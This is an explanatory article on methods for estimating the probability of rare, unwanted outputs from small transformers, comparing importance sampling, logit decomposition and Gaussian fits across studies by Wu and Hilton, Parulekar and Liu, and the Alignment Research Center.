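Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens. The models always chose their most likely next token, and the rare event was that they chose a particular token. Wu and Hilton measured its true probability with 4.3 billion samples, and it was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

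- *Independent token gradient importance sampling* makes input tokens more common if the model's gradient suggests that they favour the target. It treats each position separately.
- *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* changes one token at a time in a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens.
- *Quadratic logit decomposition* splits each internal activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
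- *Gaussian logit difference* fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

Both importance-sampling methods beat the other two. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition came third, and the Gaussian fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the two methods that did worse because those methods do not need to find an input that causes the failure. If an estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, gradient descent can lower it directly. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is already standard practice. An estimate from activations could provide a gradient even when every sampled input is safe.

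Suppose the gap is normally distributed with a mean five standard deviations below zero, and the failure occurs when the gap reaches zero. The failure probability is then 1 in 3.5 million. A Gaussian fitted to 10,000 samples estimates it to within about 20%, while plain sampling would need about 87 million samples for the same accuracy. The Gaussian estimate also changes smoothly with the mean and spread of the gap, which depend on the model's parameters. But the real distribution may have a different shape so far from its centre, in which case training could lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. The poor results of the Gaussian fit suggest that this is a serious problem.

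In some cases, searching for failures cannot work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Later work weakens the case for importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that on the same models importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice, to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates. They also added a method that breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that a probability of one in a billion might become nine steps of one in ten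 each. The method works on activations and assumes a distribution for them.

Their method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, and it tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better kind of error for a safety test.

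None of these studies trained a model to lower such an estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, calculates a network's average loss from its weights without running it on any samples. This was substantially more efficient than sampling, and the paper suggests that further work could make training much more efficient when rare events dominate the loss. So far the result covers simple, wide, untrained networks with random weights.
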